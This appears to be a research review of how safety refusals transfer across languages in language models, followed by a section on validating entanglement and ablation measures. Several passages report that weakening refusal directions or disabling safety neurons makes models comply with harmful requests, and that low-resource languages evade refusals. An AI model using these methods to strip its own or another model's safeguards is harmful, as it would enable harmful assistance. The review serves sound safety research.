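Unlearning and edits target particular facts, while safety training changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests, for example by teaching it to refuse to help with crimes. Developers do most of this training in English. If the model also refuses in Swahili, refusal may rely on the same parts of the network in both languages.

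To refuse a harmful request in Swahili, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then turn that recognition into a refusal. A model can use the same mechanism across two languages for one of these steps but not the other, and some studies appear to disagree because they test different steps.

### Training against toxic text

Earlier studies had found that training models in English to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach found much better transfer when they trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024). They trained six models on about 24,600 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to prefer the non-toxic one.

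They then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion weights, the average probability that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Because mGPT was a base model without earlier safety training, the English examples must have caused the drop. In the four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the probability fell only to between 14.5% and 23.2%, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' weights.

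Using English text, Li and colleagues also identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. Training made the 36 neurons less active on toxic prompts across the languages, and turning them down directly in the original model lowered its average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032. This is better evidence that the languages share a mechanism than the training result alone, although turning down random neurons would show how much of the drop was specific to these 36.

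Toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences mGPT represented much like their English translations. The reduction in toxicity had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of prompts that the researchers could match to their translations by comparing activations. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least training text of the 17 languages. The shortage of text could therefore explain both the weaker similarity and the weaker transfer.

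### A shared representation of refusal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Weakening the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in all 14 languages tested, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. Strengthening the English direction made models refuse more often. In most languages, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2-9B didn't refuse fell to 0%.

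Yoruba was the exception. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% of those in Yoruba. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English mainly to the recognition step, because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba, and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. Poor separation can't be the whole explanation, because German scored lower than Yoruba, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

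### Languages with little training text

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

These starting rates create a ceiling effect. Weakening refusal can raise compliance by 95 points in English but by only 8 in Tajik. Ivanova corrects for this in the same way as the formula for edit transfer, by dividing the change in compliance by the room it had to rise. An effect of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means no change. Applied to her compliance rates, the formula gives:

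| Direction taken from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction affects all four languages. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect any language, including their own. That conclusion is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, because the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

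The numbers in the last two columns are sensitive to small changes in compliance because it had so little room to rise. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point moves the score by about 0.12. The −1.30 for Bashkir corresponds to a fall in compliance from 88% to 72%, which is a real change but much less dramatic than the score makes it seem.

Strengthening refusal avoids this ceiling. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse in these languages, even though harmful requests seldom make it do so. The same change might also make it refuse harmless requests, which would need a separate test.

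Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal harmful requests produce in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If r is the vector that separates harmful from safe requests in a language, then:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Replacing literal translations of the requests with locally natural wording changed the share by at most about 3 percentage points, so literal translation doesn't explain the low values.

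Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety transfer to these languages is severely limited. However, they compared activations and did not test whether the models refused. Their main scores also come from a single layer. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction most resembles the English one at a different layer from the one she used for her main comparison.

The low retained shares are compatible with the strong effects of the English direction in Bashkir and Tajik. The retained share measures whether a harmful request in another language produces the English signal, while the interventions measure whether the model responds to that signal once it is present.

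### Shared safety neurons

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for individual units behind refusal. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of the weight matrices in attention layers, rather than neurons in MLP blocks. A language's safety neurons are those that rank in the top 3% of their layer for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. Shared safety neurons are the ones that also belong to the English set:

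shared(language) = safety neurons(language) ∩ safety neurons(English)

The shared safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of all neurons. The definition counts only neurons shared with English, so it excludes any that Korean and Thai share but English doesn't. It therefore can't show whether English is the hub through which other languages share safety neurons.

Zhang and colleagues report that models refuse more reliably in languages with more safety neurons, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. On average, the top neurons for ordinary and harmful requests overlapped by 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. If the lists of top neurons are the same length in both languages, removing the shared neurons leaves more safety neurons in Bengali than in English, although models are much less safe in Bengali.

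Disabling the shared neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, from 34% to 41% in languages other than English. Disabling random neurons had almost no effect. Disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised the rate from 30% to 67%, averaged over all the languages. Most of the effect therefore depends on safety neurons outside the shared set, although the researchers describe the damage from disabling the two sets as comparable.

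The researchers also trained only the English safety neurons, which hold about 0.5% of the weights, on 802 harmful English requests paired with refusals and on translations of these. The table gives attack success on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, averaged over seven languages:

| Model | Before training | Safety neurons | Random neurons | Safety neurons, English examples only |
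|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 8.8% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 2.2% | 13.1% | 11.0% |

The choice of neurons mattered in all three models, but in Gemma and Llama, training randomly chosen neurons still produced more than 60% of the improvement. Training on English examples alone made Llama safer but Gemma less safe.

Training on translated refusals can make a model safer in a language without any transfer from other languages, so the researchers also left out one language at a time. Without Bengali examples, the success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of requests and from 73% to 15% on another, so something must have transferred from the other languages. Repeating this test with random neurons would show whether the transfer depends on the safety neurons.

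### Shared pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Who Bridges Safety?* by studying connections between safety neurons, this time in MLP blocks. They linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. A language's shared pathways are the links it has in common with English.

Disabling all of a language's pathways in Qwen3-8B raised attack success from 33% to 83% on average. Disabling only the shared pathways, a smaller intervention, raised it to 92%. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the full set raised attack success more, as one would expect. The size of the increase is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of the refusal mechanism the languages share.

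Training the English pathways on examples in several languages lowered the success rate of MultiJail attacks on Gemma from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training random pathways lowered it only to 9.6%. In Llama, training random pathways worked almost as well, lowering the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the English pathways.

In a separate comparison, Gemma's rate fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with training on English examples only, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen it rise to 23.5% on the same benchmark. Whether English training helps other languages evidently depends on the model, which weights researchers train, and how they train them.

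Miao and colleagues also derive a condition for transfer. Let g_E and g_L be the gradients of the safety loss in English and in another language, restricted to the weights that both use. A small training step of size η changes the other language's loss by about:

change in loss = −η(g_L · g_E + α‖g_L‖²)

Here α is the weight given to training examples in the other language. With only English examples, α is 0 and the result depends entirely on whether the two gradients agree. Suppose the languages share two weights, with g_E = (2, 1) and g_L = (1, −2). The dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so English training doesn't help the other language, even though both use the same two weights. If g_L were (−1, −2), the dot product would be −4 and English training would harm the other language.

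The second term in the brackets can't be negative, so examples in a language tend to help that language even if English contributes nothing. Held-out languages are therefore a better test of transfer. In Gemma, average attack success on MultiJail across five languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% when each was held out of training in turn.

### Entanglement with the language of the answer

A model's safety mechanisms can also be entangled with its ability to answer in the right language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to compare features that predict harmful or harmless answers with features that identify the language of the prompt. They selected the top five of each kind in every layer of three models, for eight languages.

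Two such sets can share no features but still write to the residual stream in similar directions, so the researchers supplemented the Jaccard index with a measure of closeness. For each safety feature, they found the highest cosine similarity with any language feature, then averaged the five results. For harm features and Hindi in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the average Jaccard index was only 0.09 but the closeness was 0.57.

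In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, harm features were closest to language features in the late layers, where closeness averaged 0.30 and 0.34 and the features best predicted harmful answers. In Gemma-2-9B, closeness fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 in the late layers. The researchers attribute this difference to the models, but they trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen and used published ones for Gemma, so the autoencoders could explain part of it.

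Closeness seemed to predict collateral loss. When the researchers ablated harm features to make answers in Hindi safer, Llama and Qwen often stopped writing in Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued. In another test, they replaced safety features for Vietnamese with ones for Chinese:

| Model | Closeness of the two sets | Fall in share of lines written in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.4 points |
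| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 61.3 points |

The order is as predicted, but three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and in the late layers of Qwen. English shared the fewest with the others. In the late layers, its Jaccard index with any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. A direction can be similar in two languages even if its strongest features differ, for instance because of feature splitting, so this low overlap doesn't necessarily contradict the wide reach of the English refusal direction. The measure is also coarse, since the index for two sets of five features can only be 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.

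### Safety examples in other languages

Many released models may have had some safety training in languages other than English. If a few hundred French examples taught a model to refuse in French, its French refusals are not evidence that safety training in English carried over to French.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more controlled design. It starts from Llama models with their refusal behaviour suppressed, then trains them on English only, six high-resource languages, every language except English, or all twelve. The 8-billion-weight model is also trained separately on each non-English language. Traces of the original safety training may survive the suppression, so a base model such as mGPT is a cleaner starting point. The amount of data also differs, from 2,889 examples for English alone to 34,668 for all twelve languages. Keeping the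 total fixed would separate the effect of more languages from that of more examples.

### Poor comprehension and over-refusal

A model that can't understand a request in Yoruba can't recognize it as harmful, even if it uses the same safety mechanisms for Yoruba and English. Any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even if it is useless. In Ivanova's test, Qwen complied with about 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

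Miao and colleagues argue that comprehension is not the main problem, citing a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly but complied with a harmful request in the same language. But a model can know a common fact in a language and still misunderstand a different request. A stricter test would ask the model harmless questions about the same subjects as the harmful requests, and also ask it to judge whether each request is harmful. If the model does well on both and still complies with the harmful requests, it probably recognizes the harm but fails to act on it by refusing.

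Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, causes the opposite mistake. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% in every language. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones can serve as a control, like the control facts in unlearning:

specific transfer = drop in compliance on harmful requests − drop in compliance on harmless requests

If safety training in English lowers compliance in Thai by 50 points on harmful requests and 40 points on harmless ones, only 10 points of the transfer are specific to harmful requests.

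Safety training has increased over-refusal in some models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training improved safety in languages absent from the training data almost as much as in those included. The training also made the Apertus model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and Olmo substantially more likely. Further preference training reduced these refusals while keeping attack success low. Miao and colleagues tested their own models on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. They do not break these rates down by language, so an increase in one language could go unnoticed.

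### Transfer in one direction

The English direction had an effect of 0.81 in Bashkir, while the Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 in English. Symmetric scores such as the Jaccard index, the cosine similarity and the number of shared safety neurons cannot show this difference.

Oppong and colleagues' retained share depends on the order in which the two languages are compared, but only because their vectors differ in length. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the English vector is about 1.7 times as long as the Swahili one. The Swahili vector therefore retains 27% of the English signal, while the English vector would retain 78% of the Swahili signal. These percentages don't show which language's safety training would help the other. To measure that, an experimenter has to train separate copies of the same starting model, one in each language, and test each copy in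 both.

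## Checking the measures against known structure and against each other

Nobody has a complete account of which computations a language model's capabilities share, so researchers can't check an entanglement score directly against the correct value. They can instead apply the measure to a system whose structure they know, compare it with other measures on the same model, or test whether it predicts how much removing a capability damages the model's other capabilities.

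### Disabling transistors in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers know what every part of this chip does. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

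Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling one of the remaining 385 affected only some of the games. In an ablation table, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation. But the chip has no circuits for particular games. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to think of one as a Donkey Kong transistor.

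The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needs. But a transistor that only one of the three games needs isn't necessarily specialized, since a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would mean more if the chip could run a single operation over and over. The equivalent for a language model is to test many narrow tasks instead of a few broad ones.

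### The same function learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network could have learned one adder and used it for both. To find out, the researchers froze the weights and trained a binary mask that kept only the weights needed for a + b. They then inverted the mask, which removed those weights and kept the rest. Accuracy after the removal was:

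| Network | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent, one sum at a time | 4% | 96% |

The networks had learned a separate adder for each sum, even when the recurrent network received the sums one at a time and could have reused the same adder.

In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Even when low overlap is due to duplication, it can be a good guide to whether a capability can be removed separately, since these networks could lose one adder and keep the other.

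Csordás and colleagues masked weights instead of neurons because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights. Later results from Merullo and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, and results from Elhelo and colleagues on question formats, suggest similar duplication in language models.

### Capabilities trained into a chosen place

A more direct check is to build a network with a known separation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which parts of the network each training example can change. They trained a small autoencoder on handwritten digits, with half of its encoding reserved for 0 to 4 and half for 5 to 9. A decoder that could read only the second half reproduced 5 to 9 well but gave nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Without this control, an encoding learned from one group of digits also works well for the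 other.

The results for a language model with 0.7 billion weights were less clear-cut. Cloud and colleagues directed the learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then ablated those neurons, trained the model briefly on general text, and finally retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge returned. The increases in prediction loss over the original model were:

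| Text | After ablation | After both rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| General | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after ablation, removing the virology neurons had raised loss on general text even more than on virology text. But 32 steps of training on general text, followed by the virology examples, removed nearly all of the general damage and left more of the virology damage. Gradient routing controls where the chosen tokens can cause learning, but it doesn't stop the model from using the same neurons for other text. The model may therefore have really depended on these neurons for general text, but in a way it could easily replace. Measuring collateral loss again after brief retraining would distinguish this from dependence that is hard to replace.

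Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter by switching the reserved units off during training on some of the other text. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, and reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They also left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it could change any weight, and measured how much Spanish the model kept after they ablated the reserved units:

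leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the ablated model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Researchers could use networks like this to calibrate other measures, because an overlap score or specificity gap should show much more separation in them than in ordinary networks.

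Some collateral loss would remain even if a capability were perfectly separated from the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment worse than a model trained on everything, although it spent more of its training on them. Not knowing biology evidently causes some loss in these subjects, however the biology is removed.

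A capability may not fall to zero when it is removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each chosen domain its own small module beside every MLP block, a method tested in models with up to 5 billion weights. Removing a module gives nearly the same result as never training on its domain. In a test with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the full model had after 65% of its training. A model whose deadline module had been removed predicted them as well as the full model had after 61%. Most of what a model needs to predict a deadline story can be learned from other stories, so an experimenter who expected complete failure would wrongly conclude that the removal had not worked.

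### Patching and ablation at the same unit

Most localization methods estimate the effect of patching a unit, whereas collateral loss is measured by ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the effects of patching and ablation can differ greatly even if no other unit compensates.

A unit can look decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of two units' contributions is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each unit contributes −0.5 on one input and +1 on another, so the sums are −1 and +2. Patching either unit from the second input into the first changes the sum from −1 to +0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either unit on the first input sets its contribution to zero, which changes the sum only to −0.5 and leaves the answer the same. The results differ because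 patching changes the sum by the difference between the unit's two contributions (1.5), while ablation changes it by the size of the current contribution (0.5).

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up the value paired with a key. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows the key itself or a disguised version that the network must decode first. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP block between prompts in the two formats flipped 85% of answers. Ablating the directions in that block that distinguished the formats still left 57% of answers correct.

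Khemais found a misleading double dissociation in another network. Ablating one attention head made the network decode every key, so it gave the corresponding wrong answer for 93% of plain keys but was still right for 96% of disguised ones. When Khemais also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the network treated every key as plain, so it was right for nearly all plain keys but misread 98% of disguised ones. Because one ablated set contained the other, these opposite patterns of damage are not evidence of a separate module for each format.

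The theory assumes that units' contributions are additive. Across 39 ablations, its predictions were less accurate when the ablated units interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Information that can be read but not removed

A probe may be able to read something from a model's activations even if no small set of units is responsible for it. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared four subject areas, including biomedicine and the humanities, with four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. It used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. A probe could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time.

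To find neurons for each subject or kind of text, they calculated:

share of a neuron for domain d = average activation size in d / sum of its averages over all four domains

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60 for any subject, but between 0.65% and 1.14% did for a kind of text.

The researchers then ablated the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain and compared the damage with that from ablating random neurons. For kinds of text, ablating the high-share neurons multiplied perplexity on the matching text by about 6 to 29 on average, depending on the model, and changed it by at most 6% on the others. For subjects, accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on the matching subject and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The damage was up to 2.4 times greater on the matching subject, although Armstrong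 and colleagues describe it as flat. Subjects can therefore be partly separated, but much less easily than languages.

An overlap score would not have shown this difference. The Jaccard index between two subjects' sets was below 0.002 for most pairs and never above 0.017, while random sets of this size would average about 0.01. The selection rule keeps overlap low because a neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for one subject leaves less for the others.

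Armstrong and colleagues argue that languages have their own neurons because they use different tokens, whereas questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training data to test it. Most of the Spanish and Chinese neurons were in the final layers, so ablating them may mainly remove the ability to produce words in those languages. Armstrong and colleagues' method could also miss neurons that affect the answer without being especially active. Han and colleagues, who selected neurons by their effect on the answer, found clearer separation between several kinds of reasoning.

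The separation between kinds of text also looked cleaner than it was because the table had no column for maths. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did, although the problems are in English.

### A coding region before and after compression

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, found the same link between code and maths by a different method. They scored each weight by its size times its gradient on computer code. They kept the top 0.5%, excluded any that were also in the top 0.5% for ordinary text, and set the rest to zero. The control removed the same number of other weights of similar size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

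| Weights removed | Coding | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| Coding region | 0% | 18.0% | 68.4% |
| Control | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The studies share two other models, and on both they agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. In Llama-3.2-3B, maths scores fell 24 points more than in the control when Armstrong and colleagues ablated code neurons, and 8 points more when Kum and colleagues removed the coding region. In Mistral-7B, the differences were 16 and 7 points.

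Kum and colleagues also tested whether a coding region found in one version of a model still matters in another. They rounded the weights to four bits, set 30% of them to zero, or fine-tuned the model with a low-rank update instead of changing every weight. When they repeated the localization on the new version, they recovered only 22% to 73% of the original region. When they repeated it on an unchanged model with different text samples, they recovered more than 92% on average.

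Yet removing the original region still eliminated or nearly eliminated coding ability in almost all of the 21 comparisons. The researchers separately removed the weights found in the region both before and after the change, those found only before, and those found only after. Removing the first group did the most damage in 20 of the 21 comparisons. In one four-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B, removing 4.2 million weights found both times lowered the coding score from 48.8% to 0.6%, while removing 6.1 million found only before the change lowered it to 18.9%. The overlap score counts every weight equally, although the weights that stayed in the region usually mattered most.

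These results cover fairly mild changes. The fine-tuning comparison also used two models trained separately from the same starting point, so it does not follow a region through further training.

### Whether a score predicts the cost of removal

For a developer, the most useful test of a score is whether it predicts how much damage a removal will do. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) introduced an entanglement score for this purpose. The score is higher when the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept are more intermingled in the model's representations before unlearning. The researchers split their data to give low, medium and high scores. Every unlearning algorithm they tested did worse with high entanglement than with low, though the drop was much larger for some than for others.

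However, dividing the data differently changes more than entanglement, so the examples in a highly entangled set might be harder to forget for some other reason. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes a more controlled test that keeps the data and the algorithm fixed and compares models that differ in entanglement. Collateral damage was greater in the more entangled models. This is better evidence that entanglement itself increases collateral damage, although entanglement that researchers create deliberately may differ from the kind that arises in ordinary training.

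A score's predictions can also depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared how strongly each fact was connected to other facts with how well the model recalled it. The average correlations were:

| Stage | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP, which trains the model towards generic answers | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | −0.25 to −0.14 |

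Well-connected facts were the easiest to recall both at first and after WHP, but they were the least likely to survive gradient ascent. The paper's explanation is that gradient ascent on many connected facts repeatedly changes the weights they share. Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and it concerns the facts to be forgotten, not the damage to everything else. The score also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the prompt, ranging from 1.4 to 71 for one Harry Potter prompt.

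A score that requires access to a model's activations should predict collateral loss better than a guess based on topic. In an experiment in *TOFU* (2024), unlearning facts about invented authors did more damage to facts about other invented authors than to facts about real ones. Someone could have predicted that order without looking inside the model. A good test would score many capabilities in advance, remove each to the same extent, and check whether the scores predict collateral loss better than topic similarity does. Holmström and colleagues' finding that ILO predicts cross-lingual transfer is encouraging, but good transfer to a language doesn't establish that removing the language would do much damage to other capabilities.

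### When the scores disagree

Each pattern below has several possible explanations, and a further experiment can usually distinguish them.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap, low collateral loss | The tasks use the shared units differently; backup units compensate; the tests miss the damage | Ablate only the shared units, with and without holding later units at their normal values, and measure probabilities as well as accuracy |
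| Low overlap, high collateral loss | The set contains a few units that everything needs; the ablation causes general disruption; one task needs the other's output | Exclude critical neurons, try other replacement values, then supply the missing output in the prompt |
| Low overlap, low collateral loss, same operation | The network learned the function twice; it uses two different methods | Compare the intermediate steps and the errors on unusual inputs |
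| High similarity, low cross-lingual transfer | A few directions dominate the similarity score; later layers treat the languages differently; the training changed only language-specific output | Recompute the score with shuffled sentences, then swap activations between languages at several layers |
| Low similarity, high cross-lingual transfer | The languages share a few important features; the training caused general damage or taught a general habit | Test control questions in every language, then ablate the shared features |
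| Large patching effect, small ablation loss | Several units carry the same information; the unit differs greatly between inputs but contributes little on the current one; backup units compensate | Ablate the units together, then repeat with later units held at their normal values |
| A probe succeeds, but ablation is not specific | The model does not use the information; many shared units carry it; localization missed the relevant units | Remove the probe's direction and check the answers, then repeat the ablation with units chosen by their effect on the output |
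| A new localization finds different units, but the old ones still matter | The most important units stayed the same; the localization is unstable; either set is enough to disrupt the capability | Repeat the localization on an unchanged model, then separately ablate the units found both times, only before and only after |
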